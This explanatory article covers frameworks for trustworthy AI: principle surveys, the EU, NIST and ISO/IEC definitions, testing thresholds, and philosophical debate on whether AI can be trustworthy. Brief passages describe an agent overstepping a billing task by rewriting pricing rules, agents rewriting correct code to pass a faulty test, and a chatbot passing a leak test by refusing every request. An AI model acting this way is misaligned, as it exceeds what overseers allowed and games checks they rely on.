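# Shared frameworks for trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI: definitions, principles, checklists and automated checks

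## Who writes shared principles for AI, and how a principle becomes a check

Since about 2016, governments, companies, engineering associations, open-source foundations and campaign groups have published statements that artificial intelligence (AI) should be fair, safe, explainable and respectful of privacy. People in the field call these general statements principles, and speak of "trustworthy", "responsible" or "ethical" AI. A typical principle is "AI systems should respect people's privacy". Hardly anyone disagrees with it, but it is too general for an engineer to do much with. Many of these organizations have since tried to turn their principles into something a person can check, such as a list of questions for a development team, a software test or a technical standard.

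In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) collected 112 such documents published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies wrote 54 of them, companies 26 and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 32. The researchers checked each document for 25 ethical topics. Public bodies covered 16.6 topics on average, NGOs 15.5 and companies 12. Company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages against 39 and 46 for the other two groups, which may partly explain why they covered fewer topics. The NGO group combines professional associations and advocacy groups, although the two want rather different things from a common framework.

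### Four kinds of author

Open-source foundations are non-profit organisations that host software anyone may use and change. A foundation cannot know what others will build with its code, so it needs rules that any project can apply. In 2019 LF AI, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI, set up a committee to write guidelines for open-source AI projects, standardise the vocabulary and create a badge or certificate for projects that met the guidelines. Fairness alone had more than 20 definitions, according to an article by Debmalya Biswas of Philip Morris International that accompanied a talk at a Linux Foundation summit in December 2020. Biswas also complained that the published codes contained very little detail on how to apply them.

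Technical and professional bodies want properties that an engineer can test. VDE (2022), the German association of electrical engineers, announced a specification for measuring how well AI systems comply with values such as transparency and fairness. It would grade each system from A to G, like the energy labels on household appliances. A buyer could then compare two products at a glance, provided that different ways of being transparent can be ranked on one scale.

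Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies, including governments and international organisations, often wrote their documents to prepare for later regulation. More than half of these documents discussed particular laws in detail, compared with about one in five company documents. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces most definitions in today's standards and regulations back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's 2019 text, and the definition in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is close to the OECD's later revision. Lawmakers now assign legal duties using wording derived from the OECD's, although the OECD wrote its definition for non-binding texts and has stated that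 it deliberately leaves liability aside.

Public-interest groups want to protect the people whom AI systems affect. In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on draft guidance about automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other US groups replied with a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had applied the draft to AI models that recommend houses to buyers and may steer them by race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when a team defines what to measure and why. A team can run an evaluation flawlessly and still miss discrimination because it never set out to look for it. The groups therefore asked NIST to include explicit tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes across legally protected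 groups.

Companies write principles too, and Schiff and colleagues found that they lean towards issues with apparent technical fixes, such as bias and transparency. Critics often attribute this to public relations. In *Global AI Ethics Documents*, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022) argue that dividing authors into sincere and insincere is too crude, for governments as well as companies. An organisation may use the same document to try to do good, gain an advantage over rivals, plan its own work, influence regulation and be seen as responsible or as a leader. Mexico's 2018 strategy, for instance, contains both policy plans and pride that Mexico was the first country in Latin America to join "this elite club".

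AI governance moved from statements of principle to law in less than ten years. The first wave of principles appeared between 2016 and 2019, and the OECD and a European Union expert group both published theirs in 2019. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) recounts how the EU group turned its seven requirements for trustworthy AI into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in 2020. By then engineers could also use toolkits, software packages that compute measures such as fairness scores. Biswas recommended one of these, TensorFlow Fairness Indicators, at the end of 2020. NIST published a voluntary risk management framework in 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the law firm DLA Piper lists the guidelines the European Commission has since issued on applying the Act, from prohibited practices in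 February 2025 to transparency duties in July 2026. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that drew the civil-rights letter, in January 2026.

### From value to verdict

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) concludes from industry interviews that companies widely accept the EU's principles in theory but have trouble implementing them. Several steps lie between a principle and a decision about a product. The table shows each step for an invented company about to release a chatbot.

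| Step | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something that people hold to be worth protecting | Privacy |
| Principle | A short general statement of what AI should be or respect | AI systems should respect people's privacy |
| Requirement | A statement specific enough that a given system can meet it or fail it | The chatbot must not reveal personal email addresses |
| Metric | A number computed from a system's data, outputs or behaviour and taken as a measure of the requirement | The share of outputs that contain a personal email address |
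| Threshold | The value of the metric at which a system passes or fails | None in 10,000 test prompts |
| Verdict | The decision that follows | The company releases the chatbot or blocks it |

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the AI Ethics Impact Group, contains an earlier chain of this kind, with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The group, led by VDE and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argued that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one, so people have to make and defend a new value judgement at each level. In its example, everyone around a lake wants good water quality, but townspeople who drink the water and fishers who live off the fish mean different things by that. The conflict becomes clear when somebody proposes to measure phosphate, because less phosphate makes better drinking water but supports fewer fish. The group also chose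 to stop before the last two steps in the table. Its scheme describes a system and leaves regulators and users to decide what is acceptable.

The chatbot company faces the same difficulty as soon as it turns the value of privacy into a principle. It has to decide whether it means the privacy of its users or that of people whose details were in the text the model learned from. It also has to decide how privacy ranks against other values, since a journalist may have a good reason to look for a public official's contact details.

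The requirement is much narrower than the principle. It leaves out phone numbers, home addresses and guesses about a person's health based on what they buy. One reason to choose email addresses is that software can find them, but someone still has to define "personal". A press office's address probably doesn't count, and a named employee's work address might or might not. If users type in their own address and ask for a letter that includes it, a chatbot that refuses protects nobody.

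To compute the metric, the company needs a detector and a set of prompts. A simple search for text around an "@" sign wrongly flags the press office's address and misses an address with "at" and "dot" spelled out. Ordinary customer questions will bring out few addresses, while prompts from a skilled attacker may bring out many. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that, for AI products in general, one confirmed failure shows that a failure is possible and may be reason enough to fix it, but a rate from tests designed to provoke failures does not show how often they will happen in use. The metric also depends on the unit, because counting outputs gives a reply with one address the same weight as a reply with five thousand.

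A chatbot that leaks nothing in 10,000 test prompts may still leak in use. If each prompt has the same small probability *p* of producing a leak, independently of the others, the probability of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. By the usual 95% standard, then, a clean test cannot rule out a leak rate of three in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day could leak about 300 times a day. A test with ten times as many prompts would lower the bound about tenfold, but it would also cost ten times as much. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble what users will type. Palia and colleagues hold that an absence of failures in a finite test is no evidence of absence unless the tester can justify the population, the sampling and the assumed exposure. A chatbot could also pass the test by refusing every request, so the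 company will want a second threshold for usefulness, and has to decide how to trade usefulness against preventing leaks.

Some designs automate the decision on whether a system passes. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a gate whose operators record exact thresholds in a time-stamped file before they analyse any results. The gate can pass, block or throttle a system, and a log records who signed. It blocks the system if any metric breaches its threshold or if a governance check, such as complete documentation, fails. Fixing thresholds in advance makes it harder for a team to change them after seeing the results. How to set them remains an open question, and guidance on testing often doesn't answer it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document on automated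 evaluations. NFHA and its co-signatories asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm. Palia and colleagues think that no universal passing score can exist, because the evidence needed depends on the decision. They propose that each evaluation record name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

The example so far does not specify what the company tested. Sun and colleagues propose that, for current AI, a *model* consists of an architecture (the arrangement of its computations) and parameters (numbers set by training). They define a *system* as a model plus other components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes the same distinction, describing a model as an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own. AI agents, which carry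 out tasks with software tools, usually count as systems because they have an interface, according to the European Commission's guidance on the Act. A *developer* builds a model or system, or has one built, and offers it under its own name; EU law uses the word "provider", according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website.

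Suppose the bare model passes the email test, and the bank then connects it to customer records so that it can answer questions about accounts. The model can now reveal addresses that were never in its training data, which the test could not have found. A model can also fail the test even though a filter in the finished product removes every address before a customer sees it. Palia and colleagues make the general point that a product may inherit a risk from its model, but the safety conclusion of the model's test does not carry over to the product. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) takes the same view of robustness, the ability to keep working under unusual conditions, because failures may start in the data, in other software or in the way people use the output.

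Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured the gap in a case where one would expect it to be small. They put 401 questions to the same OpenAI model through the public ChatGPT website and through the application programming interface (API), which other software uses to reach the model and which most benchmark tests use. The questions came from two benchmarks, BBQ on social bias and SafetyBench on safety. The researchers ran each question three times by each route, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses. On SafetyBench without search, the model answered 88.5% of questions correctly through the API and 85.9% through the website. With search, it answered 80.6% correctly through the API and 84.4% through the website. On BBQ, it scored slightly lower through the website both with and without search, by margins that could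 be chance. Only about 4% of the cited web pages were common to both routes.

These differences in accuracy are modest and come from one company's model in one week. Some of the variation is also unrelated to the route. In the least stable condition, 21% of questions did not get the same answer in all three runs. Even so, answers differed between the routes 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as they did within the less consistent route. The study probably understates the problem for products such as a bank's chatbot, whose own instructions, data and filters give it more ways to depart from the bare model than ChatGPT's website has.

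Courts and regulators also have to decide where in a product a fault lies. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the makers of the underlying model, because the application's own components had elicited the material. In Italy, the complaint concerned the model instead. The country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model. OpenAI regained access by adding disclosures to the service, though any personal data the model had already absorbed could have stayed there.

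Testing the whole system still leaves out the people around it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that context determines whether a system is safe, because harm arises from the interaction of technology, users and institutions. A leaked email address may bring one customer extra spam but put another, who is hiding from a violent partner, in serious danger. The deployer is usually better placed than the developer to know who its customers are, but it may be unable to look inside the product. Biswas distinguished three situations for a company that uses AI. If it trains its own model from open-source software, it can see all the code and data. If it calls a cloud provider's model through an API, it can see its own application but not the training data. If it buys business software with AI built in, it can see and control very little.

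## What "trusted", "trustworthy", "responsible" and "ethical" AI mean

Policy papers and product pages often use these four adjectives as synonyms. The distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy" comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude towards someone and trustworthiness as a property of that person. Either can exist without the other. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings, though he didn't deserve it. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust in general, and that people should trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust those who aren't.

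O'Neill judges whether someone is trustworthy by asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. A survey that asks people whether they trust AI leaves out what the AI is supposed to do, which a sensible person would want to know first.

The table defines the four terms and applies each to an invented bank that uses an AI model to score loan applications.

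| Term | Meaning | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI | AI that people in fact rely on, whether or not it deserves it | Loan officers follow the model's scores |
| Trustworthy AI | AI that deserves reliance, because it has certain properties and there is evidence for them | The scores predict repayment well, and the bank has test results to show it |
| Responsible AI | The practices by which people and organisations build and use AI with care and answer for the results | A named manager reviews complaints and can withdraw the model |
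| Ethical AI | AI whose purpose and effects are morally acceptable | The bank does not use the model to sell ruinous loans to desperate people |

Loan officers may follow the model's scores only because their employer insists on it. They rely on the model, so it counts as trusted AI, but they may not feel any trust in it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) notes that what people do is poor evidence of trust when they have no alternative. Some organisations also use "trusted AI" to mean trustworthy AI, as the Linux Foundation's AI branch did in the principles for trusted AI it published in 2021.

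The word "responsible" in "responsible AI" describes people rather than the AI. A bank can follow careful practices and still end up with a poor model, and a hobbyist may build a good one without them.

### Three official definitions

In April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, an expert group set up by the European Commission published the EU's definition of trustworthy AI. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, "respecting all applicable laws and regulations", ethical, "respecting ethical principles and values", and robust, both technically and in its social environment. These ethical values may go further than the law. The group expanded the definition into seven requirements.

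*Trustworthiness* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness for information technology in general as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are, roughly, the people and organisations with an interest in the system. "Verifiable" means that someone can measure the result and demonstrate it with objective evidence. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee for information technology, an advisory group collected contributions and distilled their common elements, which may be why the definition is so general. The specification lists 15 example characteristics, from accuracy to usability. Fairness is not among them, though it would count wherever stakeholders expect it.

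The US definition is a list of properties. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's risk management framework, a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe for people, property and the environment
- secure against attack, and able to recover from unexpected events
- transparent to the people who use it, with someone accountable for the results
- explainable (people can learn how it reaches a decision) and interpretable (they can tell what its output means)
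- protective of people's privacy
- fair, with harmful bias under control

A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST considers being "valid and reliable" necessary for trustworthiness and expects organisations to balance the other characteristics according to context.

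NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so excellent security cannot make up for unfair decisions. But strengthening one characteristic can weaken another, which makes them hard to balance. For example, a hospital that blurs details in its patient records to protect privacy may make its model worse at recognising a rare disease for which it has few examples. NIST accepts that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without showing how to resolve it. Its definition bases trustworthiness on properties that organisations can measure, but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

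The US list may also change. NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), according to the framework's website. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text explains fairness partly as a concern for "equality and equity", so the revision could affect that characteristic.

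### Four hard cases

Millions of people rely on **a popular chatbot that is often wrong**, so it is trusted AI. Under NIST's definition it is not trustworthy as a source of facts, because it fails the necessary condition. It might still be valid for suggesting party games, since NIST ties validity to a specific use. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the chatbot can come closer to being trustworthy without any improvement. If the company adds a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, users will expect mistakes, and the chatbot will come closer to meeting their expectations. The notice has some value, because it tells people to check the answers. But a person whom the chatbot falsely accuses of a crime is also a stakeholder, and may never have seen the notice.

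A model that finds tumours on scans accurately may deserve reliance even if no doctor trusts it. But doctors have good reason not to use it if the developer has published no tests, or has tested it only on patients very unlike their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes well-grounded trust, which is trust in something that is trustworthy, from justified trust, which can rest on good evidence and still be mistaken. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a model with no evidence to support it isn't trustworthy, however accurate it is.

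If good evidence does exist, the reason for the doctors' refusal matters. Some may need to see which part of the scan led to the result so they can check it. An accurate score with no explanation doesn't meet that expectation, but the developer can address this. Other doctors may dislike having a machine read scans, and no change to the model would satisfy them. NIST recommends that measures of accuracy account for how people and AI work together, which would at least reveal the refusal during testing.

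**A lawful system that most people find wrong.** A lender might use AI to find people in financial trouble and offer them loans at ruinous rates, in a country where this is legal. The EU definition gives critics the clearest grounds for calling the system untrustworthy, because it requires AI to be ethical as well as legal. They would still have to show that the practice breaches a moral principle, because the majority could be mistaken. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the system meets the lender's expectations but not the borrowers', and there is no rule for ranking the two. The system might also do well on most of NIST's list, since it could be accurate, secure and private, and harm every ethnic group equally. NIST's definition of safety covers danger to property, which might rule out the worst loans. Otherwise, NIST leaves the system's purpose to a separate judgement, in which everyone involved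 shares responsibility for deciding whether AI is an appropriate tool.

The author of an open-source component cannot know how it will be used. A camera maker may use a face-detection library to focus photographs, and a police force may use the same code to pick out protesters. The author cannot verify that the library meets the expectations of people they have never heard of, or validate it for a use that nobody has described. It makes sense to call the library trustworthy only for a stated use.

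The philosopher Annette Baier suggests in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that, for trust to be proper, the trusted person should have had some opportunity to accept it, reject it or warn the other party. An open-source author usually gets no such opportunity, because strangers can download the code without asking. The nearest substitute is for the author to publish what they tested, under which conditions, and which uses they advise against. Whoever builds the finished product then has to test the library in its new setting.

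### Can anything but a person be trustworthy?

All three official definitions apply to technology, and some philosophers consider that a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, wrote in a newspaper essay in 2019 that the idea of trustworthy AI was conceptual nonsense, because only humans can be trustworthy. He also accused industry of ethics washing, or using talk about ethics to put off binding rules. Mark Ryan developed the conceptual argument in a 2020 paper, *In AI We Trust*. In outline it runs:

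1. Trusting someone means more than relying on them.
2. The extra element is an expectation that they will act out of good will, or that they can be held responsible for what they do.
3. So only something capable of good will or responsibility can be trustworthy.
4. AI systems are capable of neither.
5. So AI systems can be reliable, but they cannot be trustworthy.

Baier's examples support the first premise. After a poisoner has tampered with food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there. They still rely on the shop, or on the poisoner's fear of its new security guards, but they have stopped trusting. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many philosophers have since treated every breach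 of trust as a betrayal, whereas Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down". The argument against trustworthy AI needs only her milder version, since a broken alarm clock may make its owner late without wronging anyone.

The second premise is more open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will. On some accounts, trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. An AI system could be trustworthy in that sense. Critics object that these accounts erase the difference between trust and reliance. Ryan likewise grants that AI can meet this standard but argues that the standard describes reliance. Replacing good will with another commonly proposed motive, such as moral integrity or a sense of obligation, does little to help the case for AI, because there is little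 reason to think a loan-scoring model has either.

Defenders of the term often reply that "trustworthy AI" refers to the people and institutions behind a system. The ISO/IEC specification allows this reading because it applies the word to organisations as well as products. A patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans trusts the developer to have reported its tests honestly, the hospital to have checked the model on similar patients, and the regulator to step in if something goes wrong. Any of them could let the patient down and have to answer for it. O'Neill's three questions also fit this reply. A model can be competent and reliable at a task, but the honesty that matters most to a buyer is that of the people who describe what it can do.

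People and institutions can also give evidence of trustworthiness that a model cannot, by making themselves vulnerable to the people who rely on them. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. Similarly, a company that accepts liability for its model's errors has more to lose if its claims are false, so customers have more reason to believe them.

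Still, a developer's good character doesn't replace testing the system, because honest companies release faulty models by mistake. Metzinger worried about the reverse, that robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving badly. A buyer therefore needs evidence about both the product and the organisation. Engineers can accept the philosophers' conclusion about trust in the moral sense and still use "trustworthy" in the weaker sense of "deserving reliance", as long as nobody takes it to mean that the machine cares about them.

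O'Neill observed in 2002 that people who have guarantees or proofs don't need trust. For most AI systems the evidence is incomplete, so verification mainly shifts trust from the developer to whoever did the checking. O'Neill also asked whether auditors and examiners are themselves trustworthy. She warned that institutions choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and that people then work towards the indicators. A developer under pressure to pass a fairness test has a reason to pick an easier test, just as a school under pressure to raise its pass rate has a reason to pick an easier exam.

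### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Article 1 of the EU AI Act gives the word "trustworthy" legal weight by listing the promotion of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object that the EU now treats trustworthiness as the acceptability of a system's risks. They reviewed research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU relies on a simplistic idea of trust and overstates what its law can achieve. In a 2022 working-paper version, they warned that the public's trust in AI may not match how trustworthy the AI is.

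Much of Laux and colleagues' criticism concerns who judges whether AI is trustworthy. They distinguish trust in institutions, such as confidence that a government body is legitimate, from trust in the individuals who design and deploy a system. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarises their complaint that the draft law left risk assessment to developers, who would in the end decide whether their own AI was trustworthy. Laux and colleagues wanted a more participatory process.

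Suppose a welfare office buys software to detect fraud. The developer finds that the software wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants and judges this acceptable. If 100,000 honest people claim benefits, about 1,000 of them will be suspected of fraud. They had no say in the error rate, and it gives them no reason to think better of the office. They might have accepted the same rate if the office had consulted claimants first and offered a quick appeal.

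This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that compliance with the Act will make people trust AI, though it is unclear how far the Act aims at that. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that, despite its emphasis on trustworthy AI, the law sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. The objection is weaker when acceptable risk is only one part of trustworthiness, because no test removes all risk and somebody has to decide how much to tolerate. It is stronger when acceptable risk is the whole definition. The lender with the ruinous loans might run a system whose risks its developer considers acceptable but which could still fail the ethical part of the expert group's 2019 definition.

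### Whether the term still works for AI agents

All three definitions are hard to apply without knowing what a system is for. The purpose of a loan-scoring model is fairly easy to identify, but an AI agent may get an instruction as loose as "sort out this customer's billing problem" and be able to read emails, change records and issue refunds. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the unpredictability of large language models and the difficulty of certifying general-purpose AI among the emerging challenges.

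Baier's account of trust is about people, but it also applies to AI agents. She argued that to trust someone is to leave something one values in their care and give them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, because nobody entrusted the decor to the babysitter. An agent that is supposed to correct one bill and rewrites the company's pricing rules has overstepped in a similar way. The comparison doesn't show that agents have good will, so the philosophical objection still stands. But it suggests that staying within the limits of a task matters much more for a system that has the means to exceed them than for a model that only returns a score.

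If a company approves each of the agent's actions in advance, it has little need to trust the agent but loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If it approves nothing, it has to rely on earlier tests, done in situations that may not resemble the present one. Most companies will want something in between, such as letting the agent issue small refunds alone but ask a person about large ones. They then need evidence about the whole arrangement, including whether the person has enough time and information to say no.

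Groups of agents add another difficulty. HIVEMIND, an EU-funded project, is building a system in which several agents based on language models develop software together. Its *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026) reports on a study of eight such systems. HIVEMIND's researchers looked for six capabilities that make a system resilient: verification, diagnosis, recovery, adaptation, anticipation and withstanding. Support for them was limited and uneven, with diagnosis largely absent and anticipation only partly developed.

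The existing safeguards mostly concerned the quality of the agents' output, and less often the resilience of the group. For example, when a testing agent rejects a piece of code, the coding agent may have misread its instructions, another agent may have passed on the wrong ones, or the test itself may be faulty. Without a diagnosis, the agents may rewrite correct code to pass a faulty test. The study covers only software development, and it describes which capabilities the systems support, not how often they fail. Even so, it gives a good reason not to infer from tests of each agent alone that a team of agents is trustworthy.

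HIVEMIND's researcher presented this work at a 2026 workshop on trustworthy AI, where participants asked how to turn resilience into concrete metrics. The organisers suggested replacing each field's separate methods with shared benchmarks, and the discussion showed how difficult that would be. THEMIS 5.0's *Policy Brief* (2026), from another European research project, instead recommends defining fairness for each use case, without a universal score, and assessing risks throughout a system's life. A shared benchmark would make products easier to compare, but, as with the bank's chatbot, a good result may not carry over to an agent with its own tools and permissions.

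Calling an agent "trustworthy" can still be meaningful if the claim specifies the task, tools, permissions and version tested. The claim needs renewing when any of these change, which could be every few weeks for some products. People who work with the agent have to adjust too. HIVEMIND describes another study from the workshop, on project managers, who may no longer be able to tell which work came from an employee and which from AI, or how much to trust either.

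## What the published lists of principles agree on

The EU expert group and NIST both defined "trustworthy" as a list of properties. By 2019 dozens of other organisations had their own lists, and researchers began comparing the lists to see whether they were converging on one set of principles for AI.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents and grouped the principles in them under 11 headings. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The other six headings (beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity) each appeared in fewer than half of the documents.

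Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University found closer agreement in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They read 36 documents and grouped the contents by hand into eight themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, and safety and security in 81%. Professional responsibility appeared in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69% each.

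Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls started with four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. In a 2019 paper that built on *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), they compared these with 47 principles from six prominent documents and found that nearly all of the 47 fitted under the four. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. The scheme is easy to remember, but it is a poor test of agreement, because most principles would be expected to fit categories as wide as "do good" and "avoid harm".

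Later surveys are larger. Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles. The five most common were transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy and accountability, much the same as in the earlier surveys. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics* reports transparency in 82.5% of 200 guidelines, reliability in 78% and fairness in 75.5%. It also has 17 principles and the same figure for reliability as Corrêa and colleagues, so it probably reuses their data and adds little independent confirmation.

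Gornet, Delarue and colleagues presented the largest survey of this kind, *Mapping AI Ethics*, at a conference in June 2024. They started with 730 documents listed in earlier surveys or inventories and kept the 436 that were accessible, in English, about AI ethics and prescriptive. They then used software to count the words and group those that tend to occur together. This revealed three broad vocabularies, one technical, one regulatory and one business. "Transparency" and "trust" appeared across all three, while talk of explainable AI stayed mostly technical.

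### How researchers count principles

In hand coding, a researcher reads each document, marks every relevant passage and gives it a short label, or code. A promise to explain decisions to customers might get the code "explainability". The researchers then merge related codes into themes and count the documents in which each theme occurs. Jobin and colleagues assigned 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two of the researchers sorted these 1,180 codes into 13 categories, then merged two of the categories into others, leaving 11. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that some early reviews, by contrast, named recurring principles without formalising how they had identified them.

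The totals depend heavily on which principles are grouped together. Jobin and colleagues put explainability under transparency, whereas (R)REPEATS, the Linux Foundation's 2021 list, has a separate entry for each. Jobin and colleagues counted sustainability separately and found it in 14 of their 84 documents, or 17%. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff's survey of about 20 major guidelines, combined it with the common good and well-being. The combined theme appeared in 73% of the guidelines, according to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), but that figure alone does not show that most of them discuss the environment.

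Counting words with software removes some of these judgements but introduces others. Gornet and colleagues found some form of the word "fair" in 72% of their documents. When they filtered the same documents with Jobin and colleagues' keywords for justice and fairness, only 18% (78 of 436) remained. The word "privacy" occurs in 305 documents, but only 106 passed the privacy filter. Presumably the filter requires more than a passing mention, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

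Each document also counts once, whoever wrote it. Jobin and colleagues' sample includes a declaration by the leaders of the G7 and a blog post by Unity Technologies, a maker of video game software. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has three entries because it published a report each year. The lists are not independent, either. The sample includes both *AI4People* and the guidelines of the EU expert group, of which Floridi was a member. Some of the agreement therefore comes from people reading each other's lists and sometimes helping to write more than one.

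The most serious limit is that coders can agree perfectly that two passages belong under "fairness" even when the passages mean different things by it. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, connects fairness with AI that "provides socio-economic opportunities for all", while New Zealand's AI Forum, an industry-led association, defines it as AI systems that "do not unjustly harm" people. A table of principles would mark both documents as including fairness, but an excellent AI tutor that only rich families can afford would fail the first version and could pass the second.

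The treatment of privacy varies just as much. Fjeld and colleagues compared two government-backed papers from 2018, one Chinese and one Indian. The Chinese paper says AI could be used to gather more information than people have consented to share. The Indian paper calls for the public to learn enough about data collection to give meaningful consent. Jobin and colleagues found that responsibility is rarely defined. Some documents assign it to developers, others to designers, institutions or the whole industry. *The Ethics of Code*, by the software company Sage, assigns part of it to the algorithm.

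### The OECD, UNESCO and EU lists

The few lists that governments have endorsed matter more than a typical document in these surveys. The OECD has five principles, dating from 2019 and revised in 2024: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. The 2024 revision put more emphasis on the environment and on misinformation. Under the revised principles, there should also be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

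UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the longest list and the most signatories. Its 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Its ten principles are proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; and adaptive governance that involves many groups. "Proportionality" means that an AI system should go no further than its legitimate aim requires. Someone can use this principle to object to using AI at all, which few other lists allow.

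The EU expert group's seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group derived them from four principles. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* lists these as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They are the same as Floridi and Cowls's five principles, without the duty to do good.

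In the table, "heading" means the subject appears in the title of a principle or requirement, and "text only" means it appears only elsewhere in the document. The last column gives the nearest category in Jobin and colleagues' survey.

| Subject | OECD | UNESCO | EU expert group | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Heading | Heading | Heading | 73 |
| Fairness | Heading | Heading | Heading | 68 |
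| Safety | Heading | Heading | Heading | 60 (non-maleficence) |
| Accountability | Heading | Heading | Heading | 60 (responsibility) |
| Privacy | Heading | Heading | Heading | 47 |
| Human oversight | Text only | Heading | Heading | 34 (freedom and autonomy) |
| Environment | Heading | Heading | Heading | 14 (sustainability) |
| Labour | Text only | Text only | Text only | No separate count |
| Remedies for people harmed | Text only | Text only | Text only | Counted under fairness |

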